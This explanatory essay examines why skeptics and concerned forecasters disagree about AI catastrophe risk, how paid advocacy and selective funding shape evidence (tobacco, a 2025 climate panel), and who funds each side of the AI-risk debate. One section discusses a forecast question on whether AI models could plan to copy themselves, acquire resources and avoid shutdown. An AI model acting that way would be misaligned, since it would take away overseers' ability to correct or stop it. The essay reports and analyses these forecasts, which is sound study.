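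Their estimate after a no then follows by arithmetic, because a person's current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a yes at 20%. A yes would lower the participant's risk estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

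The *value of information* of a question is how much the answer should change one person's belief, on average. In the example, there is a 20% chance of a change of 18.8 points and an 80% chance of a change of 4.7 points, which averages 7.5 points. But points are a bad unit for comparing people at 25% with people at 0.1%, for whom a rise to 0.2% doubles the risk. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic scale, on which moving from a belief *p* to a belief *q* is worth

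*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With natural logarithms, a yes is worth 0.123 and a no 0.0057, so the expected value of the question is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. This is about 5% of the 0.562 that learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth. That percentage was typical of the best question for each concerned participant. The typical figure for skeptics was nearly 10%, but of a much smaller total, since they had less uncertainty to resolve.

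The same arithmetic limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of soon putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk accounts for the whole 0.1%. So a skeptic who says that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would change their estimate much may be consistent rather than stubborn.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would go to 1% if the typical superforecaster reached 5% by 2030. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, but the same change would not move the median skeptic's estimate. The researchers think people expect a trusted colleague to change position only if new evidence has appeared. If so, the skeptics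 did not think the safety researchers would be responding to evidence that mattered.

Some events that sound important would barely change the skeptics' estimates of catastrophe. In 2023, participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved problems on two famous lists, Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize problems. The median skeptic said 20% and the median concerned participant 10%. The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't.

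Participants may not react as they predicted, however. Concerned participants had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later cut their estimates because of policy. Another question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was below where they had started. The rankings of questions are based on conditional forecasts like these, from eleven people or fewer in each group.

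### What would bring two people closer

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their estimates closer together. The *value of discrimination* measures how much the answer should shrink the gap between their estimates, on average. A negative value means the gap should grow.

The best question on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. The median concerned participant put the chance of such a conclusion at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 1%.

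Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the range, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance, and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point smaller than the current gap. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

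The expected reduction is so small partly because people can't expect their own belief to rise or fall on average without contradicting themselves. The expected gap in points narrows only because Blake and Yael disagree about the chance of a yes. For a pair who disagreed much more about that chance, putting it at 1% and 55%, the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement. Another reason is that even a definite no would lower Yael's estimate by only 3.5 points, because 70 years would remain in which something could go wrong.

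The two sides would also converge mainly if the answer turned out to be no, which would make the concerned people less worried. A yes answer would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, and would push Blake and Yael further apart.

In late 2026 the question still appears to be open, with four years left to run. AI agents have become much better at long, unsupervised computer work, so it is far more plausible than in 2023 that they could acquire resources and plan to copy themselves. Avoiding shutdown is harder to establish. Two concerned participants thought it was the most difficult of the three abilities, and the question's wording could cover anything from restarting copies on rented servers to breaking into secure data centers. One skeptic, Blake, also expected that testers could push a model into behavior that looked like a yes, even if the model did no such thing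 unprompted. So the two sides could still disagree about what a yes meant.

The median concerned participant saw a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the median skeptic saw a 2% chance. Despite this gap, the question was not an ideal crux, because participants disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten of the 22 said it would make them more worried about AI, eight said less, and four said it wouldn't matter. Some thought it would mean that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people had learned to control it.

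These results count against the idea that the two sides differ mainly in what they expect by 2030. Their expectations do differ, sometimes enormously, but learning any one answer would not settle much. Learning several together might, but the organizers never asked how people would react to, say, five surprising events at once, which is closer to how the world will look in 2030.

### Did they understand each other?

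After the project, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew the skeptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Skeptics knew the concerned side saw rapid progress, no known way to make an AI's goals safe, and companies with reasons to be careless. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though three concerned participants and one skeptic were not.

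The researchers describe this as evidence that poor engagement wasn't the cause, calling it moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because they compared the lists themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had described their views fairly. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Being able to list someone's arguments is also a low standard, as one of the recorded calls shows.

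Blake, who then put the risk at one in a thousand, was talking with Wesley, a concerned participant. Blake agreed that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and wasn't sure that people would invent better ones in time. Wesley replied, "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that." The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why humans should be fine in nearly all of those. By then each could repeat the other's claims, but Wesley still couldn't see how Blake got from the claims to the number.

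### Near agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over a longer time, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives each group's median.

| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
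| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant therefore saw a 40% chance of at least one such outcome within a thousand years, and the median skeptic saw a 30% chance. (The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The main takeaway of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe if they look far enough ahead.

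The longer time horizon explains only part of the narrowing. The two groups' medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170, but their medians for the wider set of outcomes by the same date differed by a factor of less than five. Measured this way, most of the narrowing came from counting milder disasters rather than from looking past 2100. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. The groups were furthest apart on whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the skeptics at about 0.02%.

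Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and society to hold back some of what it could build. Their median chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

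These long-run expectations explain more of the dispute than any question about 2030 does, but I put little weight on the 30% and 40% figures themselves.

Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting centuries ahead, and people may find it easy to agree on a number when they don't have to act on it. Agreement about what to do now matters more. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

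### Many steps to disaster, or many steps to safety

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future usually fail, while concerned participants tended to reason from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

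Teshi, a concerned participant, described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance, the skeptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the other method gives 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the two sides disagree about which list describes the world, and neither can settle that by explaining its own list more clearly.

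The worldview explanation fits what happened in the calls, but it is the least tested of the explanations. The researchers inferred it from people's comments and from how little each group trusted the other's judgment. "Worldview" could also become a name for any disagreement the other explanations don't cover. The researchers suggest a useful check of whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust them on other subjects, and whether that distrust makes them better forecasters.

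*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, traces disagreement about existential risk from AI mainly to causal premises about whether people design the behavior of a complex system or it emerges by itself. The paper used several language models to break down arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It found no significant disagreement between the two sides about moral values. Podcast guests are not forecasters, and the language models' summaries may make loose talk look more orderly than it was. But experiments on AI systems could inform a dispute about causes.

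### Shared arguments, separate conclusions

These 22 people seem to have weighed the same arguments very differently. If each side had mainly lacked the other's arguments, eight weeks of exchanging them should have brought the estimates much closer, as it did for Mäs and Flache's students with their imaginary leisure center. It didn't, so missing arguments were probably not the main obstacle.

That does not show that the argument pool was balanced. People can share every argument they have and still miss the ones nobody has looked for. The concerned side included people who study AI risk for a living, while most of the skeptics were generalists who had worked on it for a tournament. The researchers warn that a concerned reader may be disappointed to find few specific refutations and many reminders that the future is hard to predict. The skeptics may not have needed specific refutations, because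 a general doubt about long chains of theory was enough. Or good refutations may exist, but nobody in the group had spent the months needed to work them out. The project doesn't show which is true, because it gave people time to discuss arguments but little time to do new research.

A later public exchange used some of the same techniques. Boeree, who hosts what she calls "anti-debates," had Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball debate whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and company leaders. After a conventional debate, each made the best case for the other's view and attacked his own, and then they looked for a synthesis. This is harder than listing the other side's arguments, because each speaker has to say where his own position is weak. Boeree asked viewers which speaker they found more compelling. To learn whether the format corrects anyone's beliefs, she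 would also need to collect viewers' estimates before and after, and compare them with those of people who watched only the conventional debate.

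## When does paying people to argue one side improve a decision?

Participants in the eight-week debate on AI risk had little time to look for new arguments. Somebody usually has to pay for that search, and the natural choice is to hire an impartial investigator. Courts instead hear one lawyer who looks for evidence of guilt and another who looks for reasons to acquit, although neither lawyer's job is to find the truth. Economists have worked out when this arrangement works better than a single investigator. The history of industry-funded science shows how paid argument can mislead.

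### One investigator or two advocates

The main economic argument for advocates comes from a model in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model. In it, a decision maker can change a policy in either of two opposite directions or leave it alone. For example, a minister can raise a hospital's budget, cut it or leave it unchanged. There may be a good reason to raise it, a good reason to cut it, both, or neither. She will change the budget only if she learns of a reason on one side and none on the other.

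The minister can't watch people search for evidence or write an enforceable contract about how good it is. She can only tie their pay to her final decision. Suppose each search takes $1,000 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of finding any.

She could hire one investigator and pay him a bonus if the budget changes. Once he has found a reason to raise it, looking for a reason to cut it can only lose him the bonus, because two conflicting reasons leave the budget unchanged. Even if he had to commit to both searches in advance, the second would raise his chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points, from 40% to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

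Alternatively, she could hire one advocate for raising the budget and another for cutting it, and pay whichever gets his way. An advocate who searches wins when he finds something and his rival doesn't, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). He never wins if he doesn't search, so searching raises his chance of being paid by 24 percentage points.

Because of this difference, the lone investigator costs the minister three times as much as the two advocates. To get him to do both searches, she must offer a bonus of at least $12,500 ($1,000 ÷ 0.08). He will collect it 48% of the time, so she pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. Each advocate needs a bonus of only about $4,170 and collects it 24% of the time, so the pair cost her $2,000 on average. If each search succeeded more than half the time, a second search would reduce the lone investigator's chance of a bonus, and no bonus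 for changing the budget would get him to do it.

This argument about incentives depends on the minister being unable to pay directly for effort or good evidence. A salaried researcher who takes pride in getting the answer right doesn't fit the model. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory and concludes that partisan agents, who care about the outcome, cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. This is an economic reason to prefer genuine dissenters, in addition to the psychological one from experiments on devil's advocates.

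Beniers and colleagues point out a problem with having both advocates search at once. If one finds something early, the most the other can achieve is to keep the budget unchanged. He will stop looking unless the minister also pays him for that outcome, but then he might collect the money without doing anything. Beniers and colleagues propose that the advocates take turns, so that the minister can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first one found. Most European governments prepare budgets this way. The spending ministries make their case first, and then the finance ministry looks for cuts. Taking turns makes the decision slower, or leaves each side less time to search.

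### What the judge must notice

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a related problem in 1986. In their model, which Beniers and colleagues summarize, the interested parties already have the facts and choose which ones to disclose. A sophisticated judge understands their motives and treats silence as a clue. For example, if a car seller has an inspection report and won't show it, the buyer should assume it is bad. An unsophisticated judge learns only what the parties tell him. He benefits most when they have opposite interests, because one side often wants to reveal what the other wants to hide.

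Both models assume that nobody can forge evidence. Milgrom and Roberts let the parties withhold it. In the advocates model, each person looks only for evidence he would want to present, so he has nothing to withhold.

The two advocates must also have similar resources. If only the advocate for raising the budget could afford to search, he would bring the minister a reason to raise it 40% of the time. In 40% of those cases, a rival would have found an equally strong reason to cut it, so the minister would raise the budget by mistake 16% of the time.

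Finally, the judge must be able to follow the evidence and willing to decide either way. A judge who hears only one side must also remember that the other side exists. In the court-case experiment by Brenner and colleagues, students largely overlooked the missing side until someone asked them about it.

### Choosing between biased experts

Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested how well people handle sources whose bias they know. In 2017 they asked 201 Americans to guess the color of a ball drawn from an urn of ten, most of them blue. Before guessing, each participant could consult a Blue expert or a Red expert, but not both. Some experts of each kind knew the color and reported it truthfully. The rest didn't know it, and among them Blue experts always said "blue" and Red experts always said "red." Participants knew how many balls were blue and how likely each kind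 of expert was to know the color.

The last two columns of the table compare participants' accuracy with that of someone who always guessed blue.

| Blue balls in urn | Share of experts who knew the color | Better expert to ask | Participants' choices of Blue | Actual gain in accuracy | Gain from the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half of each kind | Blue | 66% | +6.7 points | +16.9 points |
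| 8 | Half of each kind | Blue | 70% | +1.1 points | +8.7 points |
| 6 | 30% of Blue, 70% of Red | Red | 24% | +14.8 points | +28.4 points |
| 8 | 30% of Blue, 70% of Red | Blue | 24% | −3.4 points | +7.7 points |

When one kind of expert was better informed, participants chose that kind about three-quarters of the time, even in the last case, where it was a mistake. With eight blue balls, a Red expert says "red" 20% of the time because the ball is red and 24% of the time because the ball is blue and he doesn't know it. His "red" is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, and anyone who follows it will do worse than by always guessing blue. A Blue expert is less often informed, but when he says the ball is red, he must know that it is red. Participants who asked the wrong expert and believed him were 3.4 points less accurate than if they had asked nobody, a difference small enough to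 be due to chance.

Participants also underused the most valuable reports. When a Blue expert says "red," the ball is certainly red, yet participants often guessed blue. This is like ignoring an oil company that admits its product causes harm. Montanari and Nunnari conclude that people simply listen to the most reliable source and give too little weight to what was likely beforehand.

The experiment doesn't test advocacy itself, since nobody heard both experts. In this setup, a perfect reasoner who heard both would be no more accurate than one who heard only the better expert. Hearing both spares the listener from working out which expert is better, which these participants found difficult even when given every probability. Readers of a public controversy don't know the probabilities and may not know who is biased.

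### How honest results can mislead

A funder can exploit such readers without forging anything. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated scientists comparing an established treatment with a new one that is in fact slightly better. The scientists test the new treatment, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policymakers do no research, start out doubting the new treatment, and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly. In many simulations, the scientists correctly agreed that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

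Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients, a new one cures 55%, and 100 scientists each try the new one on ten patients. By chance alone, about 26 of them will see fewer than five patients recover. If a funder circulates only those 26 studies, all of them honest, policymakers will see results for 260 patients with a cure rate of about 35%.

Suppose a policymaker thinks the true cure rate is equally likely to be 55% or 45%. Each recovery should multiply the odds in favor of the new treatment by 55/45, and each failure should divide them by the same ratio. The 26 selected studies have about 78 more failures than recoveries. On average, a scientist's ten patients include only one more recovery than failure, so the policymaker would need to hear directly from about 78 scientists to cancel out the selected studies. If he hears from ten, he will put the odds against the new treatment at more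 than 800,000 to one, even though it is the better one.

A more alert policymaker would reach the opposite conclusion from the same 26 studies if he knew that there were 100 studies in total and that the funder had circulated every unfavorable one. He would expect about 26 unfavorable studies if the new treatment is better and about 50 if it is worse, so receiving only 26 would be strong evidence for the treatment the funder was attacking. The sophisticated judge of Milgrom and Roberts reasons this way, but he needs to know how many studies there were, which a propagandist has no reason to tell him.

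The propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only those that suit him. In that case he should make each study as small as possible. The table shows what a funder could expect from testing the same new treatment on 1,000 patients.

| How the funder divides 1,000 patients | Chance that a study makes the new treatment look worse than the old | Expected number of such studies |
|---|---|---|
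| 1,000 studies of one patient | 45% | 450 |
| 100 studies of 10 patients | 26% | 26 |
| 10 studies of 100 patients | 13% | 1.3 |
| One study of 1,000 patients | Less than 0.1% | Almost none |

Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist is often more effective when selecting from other people's research than when producing their own. Selection costs less, and nobody can dismiss the results because the propagandist paid for them. It works best when the true difference is small, studies are small, many scientists work on the question, and policymakers listen to few of them. If a policymaker keeps listening to ten scientists while the field grows, the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

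The model exaggerates people's gullibility by having policymakers take every result at face value and count a result twice if they get it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist lost some influence, but the pattern remained.

They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who always reports one result for each side. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in roughly this way. In the simulations, policymakers who relied on the journalist still moved toward the truth, but never faster than those who saw two results picked at random, and often much more slowly. An organizer who trims a pool of arguments to equal numbers for each side makes the same mistake as the journalist.

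*Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) suggests why an honest journalist might report that the evidence is mixed even when it isn't. In its model, some journalists secretly work for one side and report that the evidence is clear, so an honest journalist can protect her reputation by reporting that it is mixed. Interest groups can hire advocates with scientific credentials, who give her a second side to quote.

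### Tobacco

Weatherall and colleagues built their model to explain what cigarette companies did, drawing on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who documented it from papers released in lawsuits. In 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely read magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton." The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumors. The heads of six large US tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, and in December 1953 they agreed to respond to the research with scientific work of their own.

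In 1954 tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a respected geneticist, C. C. Little. Its stated purpose was to support research on tobacco and health. That year it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable studies and questioned the others. The industry also funded research and published the results only if they helped its case. Its own scientists had already found links between smoking and disease.

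Some of the research that tobacco companies funded was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the companies valued his work because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame. A funder can mislead the public by choosing which topics to support, even when the findings are true.

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call a similar strategy "industrial selection." The funder finds scientists whose usual methods tend to give the answer it wants and pays them to do more research. Weatherall and colleagues cite a class of heart drugs as an example. Industry paid for studies that measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and these studies found them very successful. Later studies counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. The industry-funded scientists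 could have been entirely sincere, so checking whether grantees believe what they argue does not protect against this kind of bias.

It is hard to measure how much the tobacco campaign delayed regulation, because smoking was popular among doctors and legislators and the companies also gave a lot of money to politicians. The simulations show that selective funding could have caused much of the delay, and the documents show that the companies intended it to. Neither shows how much sooner the public would have accepted the danger without the campaign.

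The companies had more freedom to argue their side than advocates have in the economic models. They presented the committee as a research body, so readers had less reason to treat its output as one side's case. They also withheld the most important findings, which no opponent could show readers until lawsuits forced the companies to release the documents in the 1990s.

### The 2025 climate panel

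In 2025 the US government commissioned a critique of the scientific consensus on climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists preparing the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The five were known skeptics, and they gave their report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

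The department published the report in July. According to its summary (Department of Energy, 2025), the panel concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide seems to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good, and that US policies would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* gives as background that the EPA was then proposing to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

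The sponsors argued that dissent had been missing. The panel's stated purpose was to "provide clarity and balance," and the Department of Energy called its report a critical assessment of "the conventional narrative." Moynihan had made a similar case for filling Team B with dissenters. Rotter (2026) applied the argument to a later appointment in *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment*, writing that scrutiny by someone inclined to question an assessment is "a stress test" and no threat to the science.

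The advocates model gives this argument some support, because people who accept a conclusion have little reason to search hard for evidence against it. But the model has an advocate for each side. The administration dismissed the hundreds of scientists who were writing the mainstream assessment and then added five critics, so within the government it replaced one side with the other.

Outside scientists, including the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, supplied the missing side in a 450-page response. According to Dessler (2026), in *The Fix Is Still In*, they found that the panel had quoted the literature selectively, omitted contrary results and made simple mistakes. The California Air Resources Board (2025), the state's climate regulator, also objected to "cherry-picked claims" and to the way the department had developed the report. Dessler is not neutral, and calls the report fossil-fuel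 propaganda, but anyone can check a charge of omission by looking up the omitted studies.

An advocate may reasonably leave out contrary evidence if the audience knows he is an advocate and an opponent speaks before the decision. The department instead described the five as independent scientists evaluating the existing literature. Its *Notice of availability* (2025) called the report a draft and asked for public comments, so critics could reply, but the EPA had received the report about two months earlier.

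Dessler's most useful objection is that nobody independent was checking the panel's answers. When a scientist submits a paper to a journal, an editor decides whether the author has dealt with the reviewers' criticisms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which writes the main international assessments, appoints review editors to verify that its authors have responded to every comment. Dessler argues that without such a person, authors will naturally tend to dismiss criticism that hurts. In November 2026 he wrote that an author on the panel he was criticizing had told him of a revised report, and he predicted that scientists would consider it a sham if that panel judged its own replies. The objection applies equally to reports by people who accept the consensus.

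Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over the Department of Energy's climate working group in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on how the government takes advice from outside groups. They claimed that the panel was not "fairly balanced," according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026), and objected that it had worked in secret. The government replied that the department had assembled the scientists only to exchange facts or information, which the law exempts. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reports that Judge William Young rejected that defense in September. The department had dissolved the panel, and its lawyers then argued that the case no longer mattered, according to the news report *Judge rules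 Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*.

On January 30, 2026, Young declared that the law had applied to the panel all along. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* quotes his judgment that the violations were "established as a matter of law." He had already ordered the department to name the federal employees who had reviewed the report and to release some of the records it was withholding. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he found that disclosure had repaired the harm done by secrecy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law.

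The judgment was about procedure, so it isn't evidence that the panel's claims about the climate were wrong. Judging those claims requires comparing the report with the scientists' response. The lawsuit undid some of the secrecy, but only months after the report had served its purpose. It also couldn't make the decision maker open to either answer, since the administration that convened the panel was already proposing the repeal.

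### Conditions for paying one side

Paying only one side can make sense if the other side has already done its search. A minister who has a good reason to raise the hospital's budget learns nothing useful from a second search for the same reason, but a search for reasons to cut the budget has a 40% chance of changing her decision. A sponsor should therefore compare the total effort on each side, including work that others have paid for or done for free. The sponsor's money helps if it makes those totals more equal. The tobacco companies' money could not have helped in this way, because it paid for doubt about something their own scientists had found to be true.

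The sponsor should also publish the searches that fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a strong argument against some popular view exists, and a thorough critic would find it 80% of the time if it did. The critic has a 40% chance of success. If he fails, the chance that the argument exists drops from 50% to 17% (0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6). His failure is informative only if people can see that he really tried. Paying advocates only when they win makes them cheap, but it gives them no reason to report a failure. A sponsor who can observe the work, as a foundation can when it funds a research team, would do better to pay for the time and promise in advance to publish the result either way. For experiments, that means funding a few large studies instead of many small ones.

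Readers need to know who chose the critic and what the critic was asked to do. The critic's opponents need a chance to answer before anyone acts on the critique, and someone neither side controls should check that each side has addressed the other's main points. A court's rules provide for all of this, but a government department or foundation has to arrange it itself.

An alert audience is the hardest condition to meet. A sponsor can't hire one, and people in the urn experiment misjudged biased experts even when they had complete information. But a sponsor can help the audience by listing every study or line of argument it paid for, including those that produced nothing useful, so that a reader who sees 26 results knows whether they came from 26 attempts or 100.

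## Is the public argument about AI risk one-sided, and in which direction?

A sponsor who wants to balance the search for arguments about AI risk has to know which side is behind, and each side says it is. Skeptics point to the many people who study the risk for a living, and worried people point to the companies and investors who would lose money if governments acted on it. Both are largely right, but about different audiences. Detailed arguments about whether AI could cause a catastrophe come mostly from people who think it could, while AI companies employ most of the lobbyists who talk to lawmakers about AI.

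### Why doubters move on

The argument that the public hears too much concern about AI risk rests on a difference in motivation. Someone who concludes that AI may well kill everyone has a strong reason to change careers, recruit others and prepare answers to objections, while someone who concludes that it won't has no such reason and continues with other work. Some skeptics within effective altruism call this a motivation gap and compare it to religion, where missionaries go door to door but atheists rarely do, so a householder who waits to hear from both before deciding will hear from only one.

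Skeptics of AI risk publish fewer arguments than people who are worried about it, and the ones they publish are often weaker. Many of the few people who publicly attack the idea do so because they dislike its supporters, see them as political enemies or enjoy mocking them. A newcomer who compares a full-time researcher's careful article with a sneering thread may conclude that skeptics have no better arguments, when they may only have had less time to write them up.

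Private conversations make this worse, because a specialist who has heard all the objections can answer each newcomer separately. Suppose ten people each have a different objection with a 20% chance of being sound, and any sound one would defeat the case for worry. Each person can reasonably conclude that their own objection is probably wrong. But if the objections are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one is sound (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The true figure would be lower, because real objections overlap and most would only lower the estimated risk, but somebody still has to collect the objections and judge them together.

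For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted the risk from AI or thought their movement overrated it. About 60% of them had spent 50 hours or less on the subject, compared with his own 150. He noticed that some relied on arguments that others had already refuted, and had stopped reading before they found the refutation. He wanted to help advocates of AI safety communicate better, so even this collection of skeptical arguments was meant to help answer them. The interviews are consistent with a motivation gap, but he recruited volunteers from the movement's online groups, so we can learn little from them about skeptics who do AI research for a living.

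One objection to this theory is that careful writers are careful because they want to find the truth, and that the first people to write about AI risk lost money and status by doing so. That is a good reason not to attribute the original arguments to money, but it doesn't explain who kept working on them for the next twenty years, or why so few people spent as long on the replies.

### Pressure on critics

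In late 2021 two researchers released a paper criticizing the methods used to study existential risk. They reported that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen because they expected them to disagree. They also said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior scholars told them privately that they could lose funding if they criticized central figures. Some people tried to stop publication, and the two believed the main reason was fear of offending donors. Others agreed with them and thanked them, but asked them to keep that secret.

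The two researchers said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified, and a prominent member of the movement responded by offering to fund critical work. Their paper also covered much more than AI, and this is only their account of events. However, even a mistaken fear of losing funding can keep scholars from making an argument, because those who stay quiet never find out whether they would have lost it.

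People inside AI companies, by contrast, may feel pressure to understate the risk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". If he is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their own people are.

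### The money on each side

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to work on AI risk. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its funding for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (bringing more people and organizations into the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

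Most of this money doesn't pay people to argue that the risk is large. The biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization, for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Another $68 million went to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that skeptics can use too. The foundation also paid for the eight-week debate, including the skeptics' time. But people whose jobs exist because of a risk are more likely to look for reasons to take it seriously than for reasons to dismiss it.

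On the industry's side, Washington lobbyists received a record sum for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that six AI companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, about one for every two members of Congress. Three of the six, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had no federal lobbyists four years earlier, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that those three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year before. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

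Companies and their investors also paid for super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

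| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Payments to lobbyists for AI-related work | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government |
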